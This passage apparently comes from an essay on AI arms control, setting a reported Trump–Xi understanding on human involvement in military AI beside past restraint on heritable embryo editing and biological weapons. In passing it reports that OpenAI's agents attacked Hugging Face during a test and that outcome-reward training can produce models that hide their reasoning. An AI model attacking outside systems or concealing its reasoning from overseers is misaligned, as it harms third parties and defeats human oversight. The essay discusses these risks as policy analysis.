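The main result announced from Shenzhen was that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as Bessent told CNBC on 20 November (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes beyond the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons but is far less definite. VOA notes that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's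 account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. It also raises the question of whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. More than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work or be monitored (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Frudd reports that Bessent explained why the two governments could agree on this while competing elsewhere. He called the AI race and the military understanding "two very different" matters, and said of the race that the United States "must stay ahead". Because a promise to keep a person involved in major attacks doesn't slow a lab in either country, it is weak evidence that the two states could agree to give up a training method, which might slow their labs.

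Experts disagree about whether the American lead makes cooperation easier. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the lead gives him more room to approve talks, though Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He thinks the modest results of September may be nearly all that the relationship can support at present, according to VOA. Both can be right, since the leading country may feel secure enough to talk while the country behind does not want to freeze the gap.

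### Gene editing and biological weapons

States and scientists have given up powerful methods before. Since 2018 they have largely held back from heritable genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to children. In November 2018, the Shenzhen researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

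Other countries have similar rules. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found relevant policies in 96 countries. Of these, 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. The United States relies on a clause in its budget laws that stops the drug regulator from considering applications. The only other publicly known birth, of a third child, also came from He's experiment.

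The restraint on editing embryos may not last. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a start-up whose backers include Sam Altman, had raised $30 million to research it. Still, fear that another country would get ahead has not led any country to abandon its ban.

The comparison with AI fails mainly because no country had much to lose by waiting to edit embryos. Parents can already avoid most serious inherited diseases by screening embryos, and a few edited children would not give a state any military or commercial advantage, so in the two-state game both the gain from going ahead and the loss from being left behind were small. Bans on embryo editing are also easier to enforce than limits on AI training. Using an edited embryo requires a fertility clinic and produces a child whose DNA others can examine, while a lab can change its training rewards in a few lines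 of code.

Many countries let scientists edit embryos in the laboratory as long as nobody starts a pregnancy. An equivalent rule for AI would let labs train models however they liked and restrict only their release. But some of the danger from AI comes before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

States had more at stake in biological weapons. Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and possessing these weapons, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union helped found the convention, then violated it on an enormous scale, hiding much of the work inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian network of laboratories and factories.

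In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible. In 1994 *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, by Meselson and colleagues, traced the victims to a narrow zone downwind of the site.

Ken Alibek, a former senior scientist at Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had really stopped. This is the middle case of the two-state game, in which a state would restrain itself if it trusted its rival, but goes ahead because it doesn't. The convention has no inspection system, so it gave neither side a way to check. Negotiators spent years on one, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Alibek's account may also be partly an excuse, since the Soviet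 military had its own reasons to want the weapons.

The United States still kept to its decision to give up biological weapons. It had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and its leaders doubted that biological weapons would be of much use in war. AI labs have no such substitute for an effective training method. A lab that gives one up loses customers, who will notice within months, as well as a possible military advantage.

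The convention also bans work based on its purpose, so a laboratory may grow anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. A ban based on purpose would not help with AI training, because a company could train a model with outcome rewards for peaceful reasons and still end up with one that hides its reasoning.

Published AI models may be easier to inspect than weapons factories in one respect, because outsiders can examine them without the developer's help. Unemployment Labs found signs of Blackwell chips in open-weight models this way, and researchers can also test how readable the reasoning is in models such as DeepSeek's. Chinese researchers can't examine the leading American models in the same way, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release those models' weights, so Beijing would have to rely more on the companies' word.
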